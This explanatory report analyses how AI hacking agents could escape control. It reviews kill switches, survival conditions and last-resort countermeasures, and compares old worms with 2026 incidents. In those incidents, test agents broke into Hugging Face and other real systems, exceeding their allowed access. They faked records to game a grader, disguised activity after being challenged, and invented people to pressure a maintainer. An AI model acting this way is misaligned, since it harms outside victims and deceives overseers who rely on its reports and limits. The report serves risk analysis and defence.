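Some of the best-known malware stopped or slowed because its own code included a way to shut it down. WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. A security researcher found the address in the code and registered it during the outbreak in May 2017, which stopped most copies from spreading. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, had an expiry date and erased itself in 2012.

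Mozi's makers built it so that they could send commands to every infected device. In August 2023 someone sent a command that disabled the malware and closed some of the ways into each device. The command carried a valid cryptographic signature, so the sender must have had the makers' private key. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* names two suspects, the original creator and the Chinese authorities.

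An operator who wanted to be able to recall an agent would do best to follow Mozi's design, because copies can pass a signed command to one another without a central server, and only the holder of the key can issue it. Anyone who found WannaCry's kill switch could use it, so an attacker has good reason to avoid one like it. An expiry date works even if the operator has lost all contact with the copies, but it can't be used to stop them early in an emergency.

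None of these designs accounted for a program that might rewrite itself, as the Toronto worm did, and operators are unlikely to be able to keep the switch out of the agent's reach on a computer they don't control. The HACCA report concludes that a rogue agent would have to lack a kill switch, disable the one it had, or have a developer who refused to use it.

### What it takes to stay out of control

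An agent can lose contact with its operator for a day much more easily than it can stay out of control for a year. Staying out of control that long would require it to fund itself, which early agents may fail to do, according to the HACCA report.

The agent's goals must also stay the same as it spreads. A conventional worm's goals are fixed in its code, but an agent interprets written instructions, so its goals may change from one copy to the next. The risk probably depends on what each copy passes on. In the four-machine chain that Air and colleagues ran, each copy forwarded the original prompt unchanged, which leaves little room for the goals to change. In Anthropic's tests, copies left notes for their successors, which improved performance, but notes can also pass on a misunderstanding.

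The HACCA report leaves open whether drift would make an agent more or less dangerous. Drift might increase the danger, because copies whose changed instructions lead them to spread faster would leave more successors than copies that lose interest in spreading. Over enough generations, the surviving copies would tend to be the ones that spread best, whatever the operator first asked for. No experiment has run for long enough to test this.

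Finally, the agent must resist attempts to retake control of it. Its developer knows the model and harness better than anyone, and might write text that hijacks any copy that reads it. Copies with the same weights are likely to share the same weaknesses, so a message that works on one could work on most of them. The HACCA report points out that spare copies are therefore also a risk to the agent, because each one that defenders capture gives them a chance to study the model.

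A state that loses control of an agent might hesitate to ask other countries to help regain it, because it would have to admit what it had built. A careless developer could share the details openly, so its agent is the easiest kind for outsiders to help recover.

### Persisting and growing

An agent persists as long as one working copy is left, but its population grows only if R is above one. An agent can therefore persist for a long time with R below one. At an R of 0.9, each copy an operator launches leads to an average of ten copies, including itself, before the line dies out. The operator can maintain the population indefinitely by launching new copies, but it can't sustain itself and will shrink when they stop.

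Even an agent with R above one may die out early by chance. If copies reproduce at a steady rate and face a steady risk of removal, the chance that a single copy's line dies out is 1 ÷ R, or 83% when R is 1.2. With ten starting copies, the chance that every line dies out is about 16%. A criminal group or state could launch ten copies as easily as one, whereas a careless developer's agent would usually start from a single machine. Defenders have the best chance of ending an outbreak in its first few generations, when it is also hardest to notice.

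If an agent got through that stage, its copies might become what the HACCA report calls the "roaches of the internet". They would keep taking over poorly protected processors while law enforcement and security teams kept removing copies, so the population would stay roughly level. The report compares this to the way police contain cybercrime without ending it. Eliminating every copy would require cloud companies and governments with competing interests to cooperate, and any cluster they missed could start the process again. The report also says there may be no stable population if spare processors are scarce or other agents compete for them.

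A rogue agent cannot currently train a leading model, because that takes the resources of a large AI company. But rogue agents could gain an advantage if new methods let models learn continually from experience. Their copies could get better at finding processors, then use those processors to learn more and improve further. The HACCA report notes that AI companies could use the same methods with far more computing power and no need to hide, though they might deploy the results more slowly because they have to make them safe.

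An agent would also be much safer in a country whose officials refused to act against it, because removal depends on someone being able to reach the physical machine. The HACCA report compares this to the scam centres in Myanmar, which pay local militias for protection. It rates a partnership with a strong state as less likely, with North Korea a possible exception because of its reliance on cybercrime. Gaining such protection would require negotiation and impersonation well beyond hacking, and major powers would probably try to seize or destroy the agent. The report calls these scenarios highly speculative.

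### Last-resort options

If an agent did escape this balance, governments would have few good ways to remove it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, examines measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened humanity or the government's survival. It considers high-altitude nuclear explosions, several ways of shutting down the internet, and the release of other AI programs.

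| Option | Intended effect | Main reason it might fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids | Buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be well shielded | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Disrupting internet routing | Most networks can no longer reach one another | It needs control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Severe harm to finance, infrastructure and public safety |
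| Disabling the domain name system, which translates web names into numeric addresses | Programs can no longer look up addresses | Stored copies work for about a day, and an AI could use the numeric addresses directly | Similar harm, since people rely on names more than an AI would |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | The busiest links between networks go down | There are over 1,500 exchange points and 600 cables, besides satellite and private links | Similar harm, and repairs could take longer |
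| Releasing AI programs against it | They use up its processors or delete its copies | Nobody has built one, and tight human control might make it too weak | The new programs might also escape control |

Using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions to disable computers looks like the worst option. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for the start of an attack. The damage might also harm people's ability to respond more than it harmed the AI.

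An internet shutdown would at best contain the agent. It would stop copies from reaching new machines and from coordinating, but any copy with its own weights would keep running. People would then have to find and delete those copies without using the internet to organise the work. Vermeer considers the domain name system an easier target for the United States, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters there. But shutting it down would probably do little to a capable AI, because the system exists mostly for people's convenience.

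Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more promising, although highly speculative. One proposal would flood the rogue AI's machines with programs that use up their processing power, and another would send out "hunter/killer" programs to delete its copies. The defenders could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a hunter/killer program would need many of the abilities that made its target dangerous, and people would need a way to recall it afterwards.

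These options are out of proportion to the hacking agents that exist now. Vermeer assumes an AI that can affect the physical world and survive without human maintainers, whereas a hacking agent that escaped human control would still depend on computers and electricity that people supply. More local measures, such as dividing networks into segments or cutting power to a data centre, would suit such an agent better, but the study deliberately leaves them out. Those measures work only where someone has authority over the machines, so a response across many countries would need agreements in place beforehand. Vermeer argues that there would be no time to negotiate them during a crisis.

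## Have states, criminals and developers lost control of hacking tools?

No hacking tool has yet forced a government to consider measures like these. But long before AI could hack, people released programs that spread further than intended, and in 2026 several AI developers admitted that their agents had broken into strangers' computers during tests. An operator can lose control because a tool goes somewhere it shouldn't, or because it keeps running when the operator wants it to stop. Most known cases are of the first kind, and operators have rarely tried to stop a tool and failed.

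### States

Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, though neither government has admitted it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled through local networks and on USB sticks. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but it also spread far outside the plant. By September 2010 it had reached about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

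Stuxnet's developers lost control of where it spread, but most of those computers came to little harm because they had written it to sabotage only equipment set up like the plant's. Its escape also ended their secrecy, since a security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010 and analysts around the world took it apart. It stopped spreading in June 2012, on the expiry date in its code.

NotPetya was much less precise. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers planted it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The worm spread only through connected networks and did not search the wider internet for victims, but it still spread around the world because foreign companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. The Danish shipping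 company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its losses at up to $300 million.

Nobody outside Russia knows how much of this the hackers expected. They may have wanted to frighten foreign companies away from Ukraine, or they may not have cared. Recalling NotPetya would hardly have helped, since it did most of its damage within hours. It stopped spreading when it ran out of connected machines, and its victims rebuilt their systems.

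The WannaCry worm searched the internet for victims. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and reached about 150 countries within days, and hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. North Korea apparently wanted ransom money, but the worm had no reliable way to identify which victims had paid. Mistakes like this led some analysts to suspect that it got out before its makers had finished it. A kill switch stopped most of the spreading on the day the worm appeared.

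Both worms used exploits that the United States lost control of when the Shadow Brokers leaked the National Security Agency's tools, though the United States launched neither worm. A state could lose a hacking agent in the same way, and the thief would get a complete attacker instead of one part of an attack.

People stayed in control of the best-documented state operation to use AI agents, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, got Claude to take part by presenting the work as a security firm's tests of its clients' defences. They then used it against targets including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

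Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to check its figures.

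Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them. The agents could not continue without those accounts because Claude ran on Anthropic's servers. The operators kept control of their agents throughout, but Anthropic temporarily lost control of how people used its model.

### Criminals

Shai-Hulud, the most successful self-spreading criminal program of recent years, does not need an AI model. It first appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches for passwords and publishing keys. It uses the keys to publish infected versions of that person's packages, which other programmers then install.

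A second wave came in November 2025. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports that the worm infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under 24 hours. Breached.company reported over 800 infected packages within 72 hours.

This version also had a "dead man's switch", which could wipe a programmer's files if the worm lost its means of spreading and sending out stolen data. Defenders therefore had to worry that closing its accounts would destroy files on many machines at once. The worm understood none of this, but its creators had guessed what defenders would do and prepared for it. A program can therefore be dangerous to remove without being intelligent.

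On 11 May 2026 a group called TeamPCP attacked again. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found infected versions of 42 related packages that had appeared within six minutes. By the end of the day they had counted 169 infected npm packages, along with others in PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* describes a variant that also installed backdoors on the machines it infected.

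The worm's source code became public on 12 May, and copycats soon followed. Library staff can delete infected packages and programmers can replace stolen keys, but neither step prevents someone else from releasing a new version. TeamPCP probably couldn't end the outbreaks now.

Criminals also use AI agents. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. AI CERTs describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig uncovered in May 2026, in which an agent reached an internal database in under an hour and copied out records within two minutes. Neither agent is known to have copied itself.

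At the end of July 2026, Limacher (*AI Worms*, 2026) knew of no AI worm outside a laboratory. In October, Zhou and Freeman still described self-copying agents as a future danger.

### Careless developers before AI

Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* lists several early experiments with self-spreading programs, including worms at Xerox's PARC research centre. John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote these to do useful work on idle office computers, and described them in 1982. One night they left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop command, which stopped the worm but left about 100 crashed machines around the building.

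Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, lost control of a worm he released on 2 November 1988 to show how weak security was on the early internet. He wanted it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. But he worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep it out, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until machines stopped working. By the usual estimate, the worm hit about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

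Morris soon realised that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, mainly because he had set its reinfection rate too high. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Administrators spent days disconnecting machines and fixing the flaws. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. This is one of the clearest cases of an operator trying and failing to stop a worm.

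### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had far more staff and monitoring than Morris did, and about two months of warning signs. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the break-in used an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public in a more restricted form. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from real systems, and that failed.

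The dates in the table come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | In training, agents left notes for one another on an internal service, and some reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26 and 27 June | In a hacking test, agents took administrator control of the service | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the test but let it continue |
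| 4 to 7 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service fail | Staff found the takeover, replaced the service and resumed testing |
| 8 to 10 July | Agents built a new message board, reached the internet and obtained Hugging Face login details | OpenAI did not recognise what was happening |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out |
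| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, with the attacker unknown |
| 19 and 20 July | Agents gained wider control of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and then connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. In under 13 hours over a weekend, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised login details on four other platforms.

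OpenAI's staff had two good chances to prevent this. On 27 June they knew that agents in the hacking test were passing messages through an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how important the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

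Replacing the service deleted the agents' messages but did not change the model, whose training had included the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. New agents built another board within about a day of the restart.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, using a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know who had launched the system or which model it used. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

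On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. By then Hugging Face, unable to tell a careless developer's agents from a criminal's, had contacted the FBI.

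### What the agents were after

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' motives. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their test. METR thinks most of those who attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They thought an automated grader would check whether they had found those answers legitimately. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking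 anyone.

Over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some reasoned that it was wrong. They joined because they thought the research would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Their training may have encouraged this, since OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool.

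METR's three investigators could not read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also restricted the inquiry to the period between 26 June and 13 July, so METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or what the agents did to OpenAI's systems afterwards.

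### How OpenAI stopped them

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the leading coordinators that METR identified. METR suspects that some external process ended them but does not know what it was.

Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Staff then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

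OpenAI stopped all use of the main experimental model on 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family, which was still in light use. The clean-up took ten days, although the models ran on OpenAI's own processors and the company had strong reasons to act quickly.

OpenAI reports that its normal safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and instructions from its coding product cut attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1% of their original rate. These are OpenAI's own results, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. The findings also provide little reassurance about developers who run open-weight models without similar protections.

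### One faulty test environment, three companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported the three break-ins by Claude models. It found a fourth in August, dating from January. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models behaved quite differently:

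- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It took user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that machine to go further into the company's systems.
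- **An experimental model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped by itself once it concluded that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task and finding that it could not.

At first Anthropic regarded its three known incidents mainly as operational failures, since Claude had appeared to believe the systems were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation, concluding that Claude had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued its task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The experimental model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran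 it from earlier points.

Like the developers, the two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Other companies also reported incidents in the same test environment. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had mistaken a real website for the fictional target and broken into it during an Irregular test. Meta disclosed the next day that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a flaw in an outside service.

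CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes the Meta breach as the third such case in recent weeks. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about the company's isolation and monitoring. But Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by Shepparton News, that the breach was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are therefore evidence of one faulty environment, and counting them as three separate isolation failures would exaggerate the problem. They are better evidence about the models, because models from all three developers attacked real systems when they had the chance.

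### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

A separate incident began at Britain's AI Security Institute on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test, taking 19 unauthorised actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure one of its volunteer maintainers to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

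An alert about unusual data transfers reached the institute's security team on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the test. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits when the instructions were correct.

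### Did any agent copy itself, outlast its task or resist being stopped?

The AI cases look less alarming on copying than on the other two questions.

| Case | Copied its model elsewhere? | Outlasted its task? | Resisted being stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | No, it depended on accounts that Anthropic closed | No |
| Criminal intrusion found by Sysdig, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
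| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None reported | Partly, through accounts, keys and tools they left behind | They hid cheating, but made little effort to avoid shutdown |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | No | The uploaded package stayed online for about an hour | No, and one model stopped by itself |
| OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's tests | None reported | None reported | None reported |
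| Agents at the AI Security Institute | None reported | Partly, through accounts that later agents reused | One disguised its activity after a challenge |

OpenAI's agents sent small programs to Hugging Face's servers. One checked for new commands every five seconds, much as ordinary malware does. But the model stayed on OpenAI's processors, and the programs depended on it for every decision.

The agents left behind mostly information and access. At the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login key that another developer's agent had left in public. At OpenAI, some agents set up automatic messages to report on the scoring after the agents had finished.

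The OpenAI agent that started the message board also handed over its whole project. It met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, so it sent the newcomer its notes. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of agents. The project continued without the agent that began it, though this wasn't self-replication, because OpenAI had launched both agents. If copies on stolen machines did something similar, defenders would have to remove the shared notes as well as the copies, or new copies could resume the work.

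The agents made little effort to keep themselves running. Some deliberately ended or endangered their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, the agents that METR quotes waited for it to return or told the others that the route was closed. The agents worked much harder to hide evidence of cheating. METR found false entries in at least 96 of its records, all of them obvious small tests. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated grader rather than people.

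### What older worms share with the AI cases

The Morris worm and OpenAI's agents were both discovered because they overloaded systems. Copies of the worm slowed machines until the machines' owners noticed, and the agents' messages crashed the service they were using. In both cases, a developer had given a program an objective that seemed reasonable and misjudged how it would behave in large numbers. Stuxnet and NotPetya also went beyond their targets, but their operators, unlike OpenAI, had intended an attack.

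After the older worms, thousands of owners had to clean up their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic could end their incidents by stopping the models on their own processors, once they knew what was happening. Blocking a flaw stops a worm that depends on it, but it only delayed OpenAI's agents. The company blocked one flaw on 5 and 6 July, and by 9 July the agents had found another way out.

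## How much general ability would the agent need?

The agents that found a second way out of OpenAI's network ran on some of the strongest general models. Whether an agent that was good at hacking but otherwise unremarkable could also get loose depends on what it would have to do once it was out. The outcomes people worry about can be roughly ordered by difficulty, from spreading among neglected machines to winning a government's protection.

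| Outcome | Hacking ability required | Other ability required |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading through poorly defended networks | Using known flaws and weak passwords | Moving large files, installing software and starting a copy |
| Keeping itself supplied with machines and money | Stealing accounts, processors or cryptocurrency | Spending stolen money, passing identity checks, replacing machines in time |
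| Surviving a coordinated clean-up | Hiding and regaining lost access | Predicting what defenders will do and coordinating scattered copies |
| Winning human protectors or improving itself | Little more than the other outcomes require | Negotiation and impersonation, or AI research |

The two columns roughly follow the HACCA report's split between offensive abilities and the operational ones that keep an agent running. The report notes that if an agent needs basic competence in every area, it won't be possible until the slowest area to improve reaches that level.

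People directing an agent can do the tasks it can't. A criminal group might launder the money and rent the servers while its agent does the break-ins. If the group loses control of the agent, the group also stops doing those jobs, so the agent needs more general ability to do them itself.

### Spreading through poorly defended networks

Conventional worms have spread without any reasoning, though they had no model to carry. Agents that carry a model have now spread in laboratories, where they had more trouble with ordinary computer administration than with hacking. At the third hop of the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 90 of the 94 runs it did not refuse, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy.

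Setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine takes some flexibility. The agents in these tests chose how to move the weights and used four different methods. A competent system administrator has that kind of flexibility, which takes far less general ability than matching people across most fields.

A worm can also make up for poor skill by trying repeatedly, as long as failed attempts have little consequence. In a hypothetical example, a small model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while a large one costs $50 and succeeds 80% of the time. The average cost of taking over a machine is then $20 with the small model and about $63 with the large one. The small model could therefore be the better choice for attacking machines that nobody monitors.

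### Keeping itself supplied

An agent can get resources by theft or by trade, and trade requires far more general ability. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a cybersecurity practitioner's catalogue of what a rogue agent might try, rates agents' ability to obtain funds and to recruit people as "partial". In tests, agents could do some of the work but could not complete complicated financial tasks. The author warns that many of the evaluations behind the ratings are at least a year old, so the ratings probably understate what current models can do.

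A hacking agent could earn money from bug bounties, the rewards software companies pay to people who report flaws. But according to the HACCA report, opening an account would probably require forged documents or a person willing to pass the identity checks. The report also describes an agent that quietly diverts part of its operator's income to its own accounts, which would require deceiving the operator.

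Stealing machines avoids most of this, but an agent that runs on stolen machines has to hide well or find replacements quickly. Neither the Palisade nor the Toronto experiment required an agent to find money or to keep replacing machines that defenders took back.

### Surviving a coordinated clean-up

The botnets Mozi and Emotet survived without any intelligence of their own, but both relied on human judgement. Mozi lasted because its makers had designed it to work without a central server, and Emotet came back because people rebuilt it after the clean-up.

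An agent without an operator would have to get that judgement from its harness or its model. The threat matrix also rates resistance to shutdown as "partial", because models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests. But the matrix lists no test against several layers of defence with people actively responding.

Repeated attempts help much less here. The HACCA report points out that some steps, such as sending out stolen data without setting off an alarm, offer only one chance, and a failure may expose the whole operation.

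The break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence either way, because the agents made little effort to survive.

An agent with poor judgement could still be dangerous. The HACCA report describes a hypothetical agent that tries to acquire resources regardless of the consequences, with no patience or sense of priorities. Such an agent would probably fail, but it could do enormous damage first.

### Winning protectors or improving itself

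To bargain for shelter, an agent would have to understand and exploit the conflicting interests of many officials, which governments often fail to do. Few people would trust it. The HACCA report suggests it might pose as a criminal gang looking for somewhere remote to put its computers, but keeping up the pretence would take even more social skill. No agent has demonstrated anything close to these abilities.

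Some forms of self-improvement are easier than others. In Anthropic's tests on cheap devices, agents already did better at setting up models when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Training a better model is harder because it is AI research, and an agent that could do it unaided would hardly count as narrow.

The report therefore advises states not to give hacking agents abilities their missions don't require, such as social manipulation. This advice is sensible, but it assumes developers can add hacking skill without adding much else.

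### Where hacking skill comes from

Claude Mythos Preview was the best hacking model of early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws. The ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's announcement of the model gives the same explanation.

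AI models' ability to write working attacks improved abruptly. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for attacks in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

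Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of its own training, and "not explicitly" could still allow for plenty of security material in the general training data. There is independent evidence for the jump itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds attacks. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws, since companies had also started spending far more money on looking for them.

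If Anthropic is right about the cause, a company that trains a model to program better will also make it better at hacking, so the strongest hacking agents will be strong at many other things. This doesn't settle whether a much weaker model would be good enough.

### Small models with good harnesses

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that it often would. He is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. He tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. He gave each model the faulty code, with some explanation of what it did, and asked for a security assessment.

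All eight models found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. Results varied on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. One small model explained the whole flaw and proposed a suitable fix, while another that had done well on FreeBSD incorrectly described the code as sound. Fort concludes that hacking ability does not rise smoothly with model size and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

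Fort's experiment supports a smaller claim than that. He had already found the relevant few lines in a huge body of code, which is a large part of the work. The models had no tools and built no working attacks, as he acknowledges. When he later gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, five wrongly reported a flaw in at least one of three runs. An agent that often made this mistake would waste much of its time attacking machines that were not vulnerable.

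Fort also asked the models how they would get around a limit on how much code the attack could deliver at once. Mythos had thought of delivering it in 15 parts. None of the small models thought of this, though several proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test.

A critic made some of these points in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, and Fort replied that AISLE's record of finding new flaws matched or beat Mythos's. The record is impressive, with more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the record is better evidence of the value of good harnesses than of the ability of small models.

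Work by people with less to sell points to a mixed answer:

- Singer and colleagues (2025), whom the HACCA report cites, found that small models with a purpose-built hacking harness beat larger models without one at attacking networks of several machines. An attacker could of course give the larger model the same harness.
- Epoch AI found that Mythos turned up only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Weaker models may therefore be good enough for much of the searching.
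- Britain's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, trailed the leading models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*.

Size also does not reliably predict performance among the leading models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in a separate test by Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

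Much of this argument doesn't apply to an agent that spreads among neglected machines, because known flaws and default passwords are enough to break into them. Building new attacks matters against targets with up-to-date software, where the strongest models have the clearest advantage.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A model is narrow in training if its developers trained it mainly on one subject. IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which have between 4 and 20 billion weights, are an example. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that these models matched or beat leading models on security benchmarks. The two that ranked highest did so in matching bug reports to the right type of weakness, a skill that helps defenders but is very different from breaking into a network.

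A system has narrow ability if it is good at one thing and poor at most others, whatever its training. It has a narrow task if someone has told it to do only one thing, and almost nothing about its abilities can be inferred from that. Anthropic gave its models a narrow hacking exercise, and they broke into real organisations. In the British tests, Mythos 5 used quite different skills when it invented several people to pressure a volunteer.

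The claim that a narrow AI could escape is only interesting if "narrow" describes the AI's abilities rather than its task. If a general model assigned to hacking counts as narrow, people who expect hacking agents to escape first and people who expect general systems to escape first could be describing the same event.

Few of the agents in the recent experiments were narrow in ability. Qwen3.6-27B is a small general model, and the Toronto worm also used a general model, inside a harness specialised for hacking. These models are weaker than the leading ones at nearly everything, including hacking, so their ability is broad but modest.

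The strongest models have lopsided abilities. METR found them good at discovering flaws and weak at stealth and strategy. An operator could also make a small model lopsided on purpose by training it heavily on records of successful intrusions and letting its other skills decline. The HACCA report considers specialised agents of 1 to 10 billion weights that could run on a victim's own machines, and treats them as a possibility that depends on further progress. For now, someone releasing a hacking agent would most likely use a modest general model with a specialised harness.

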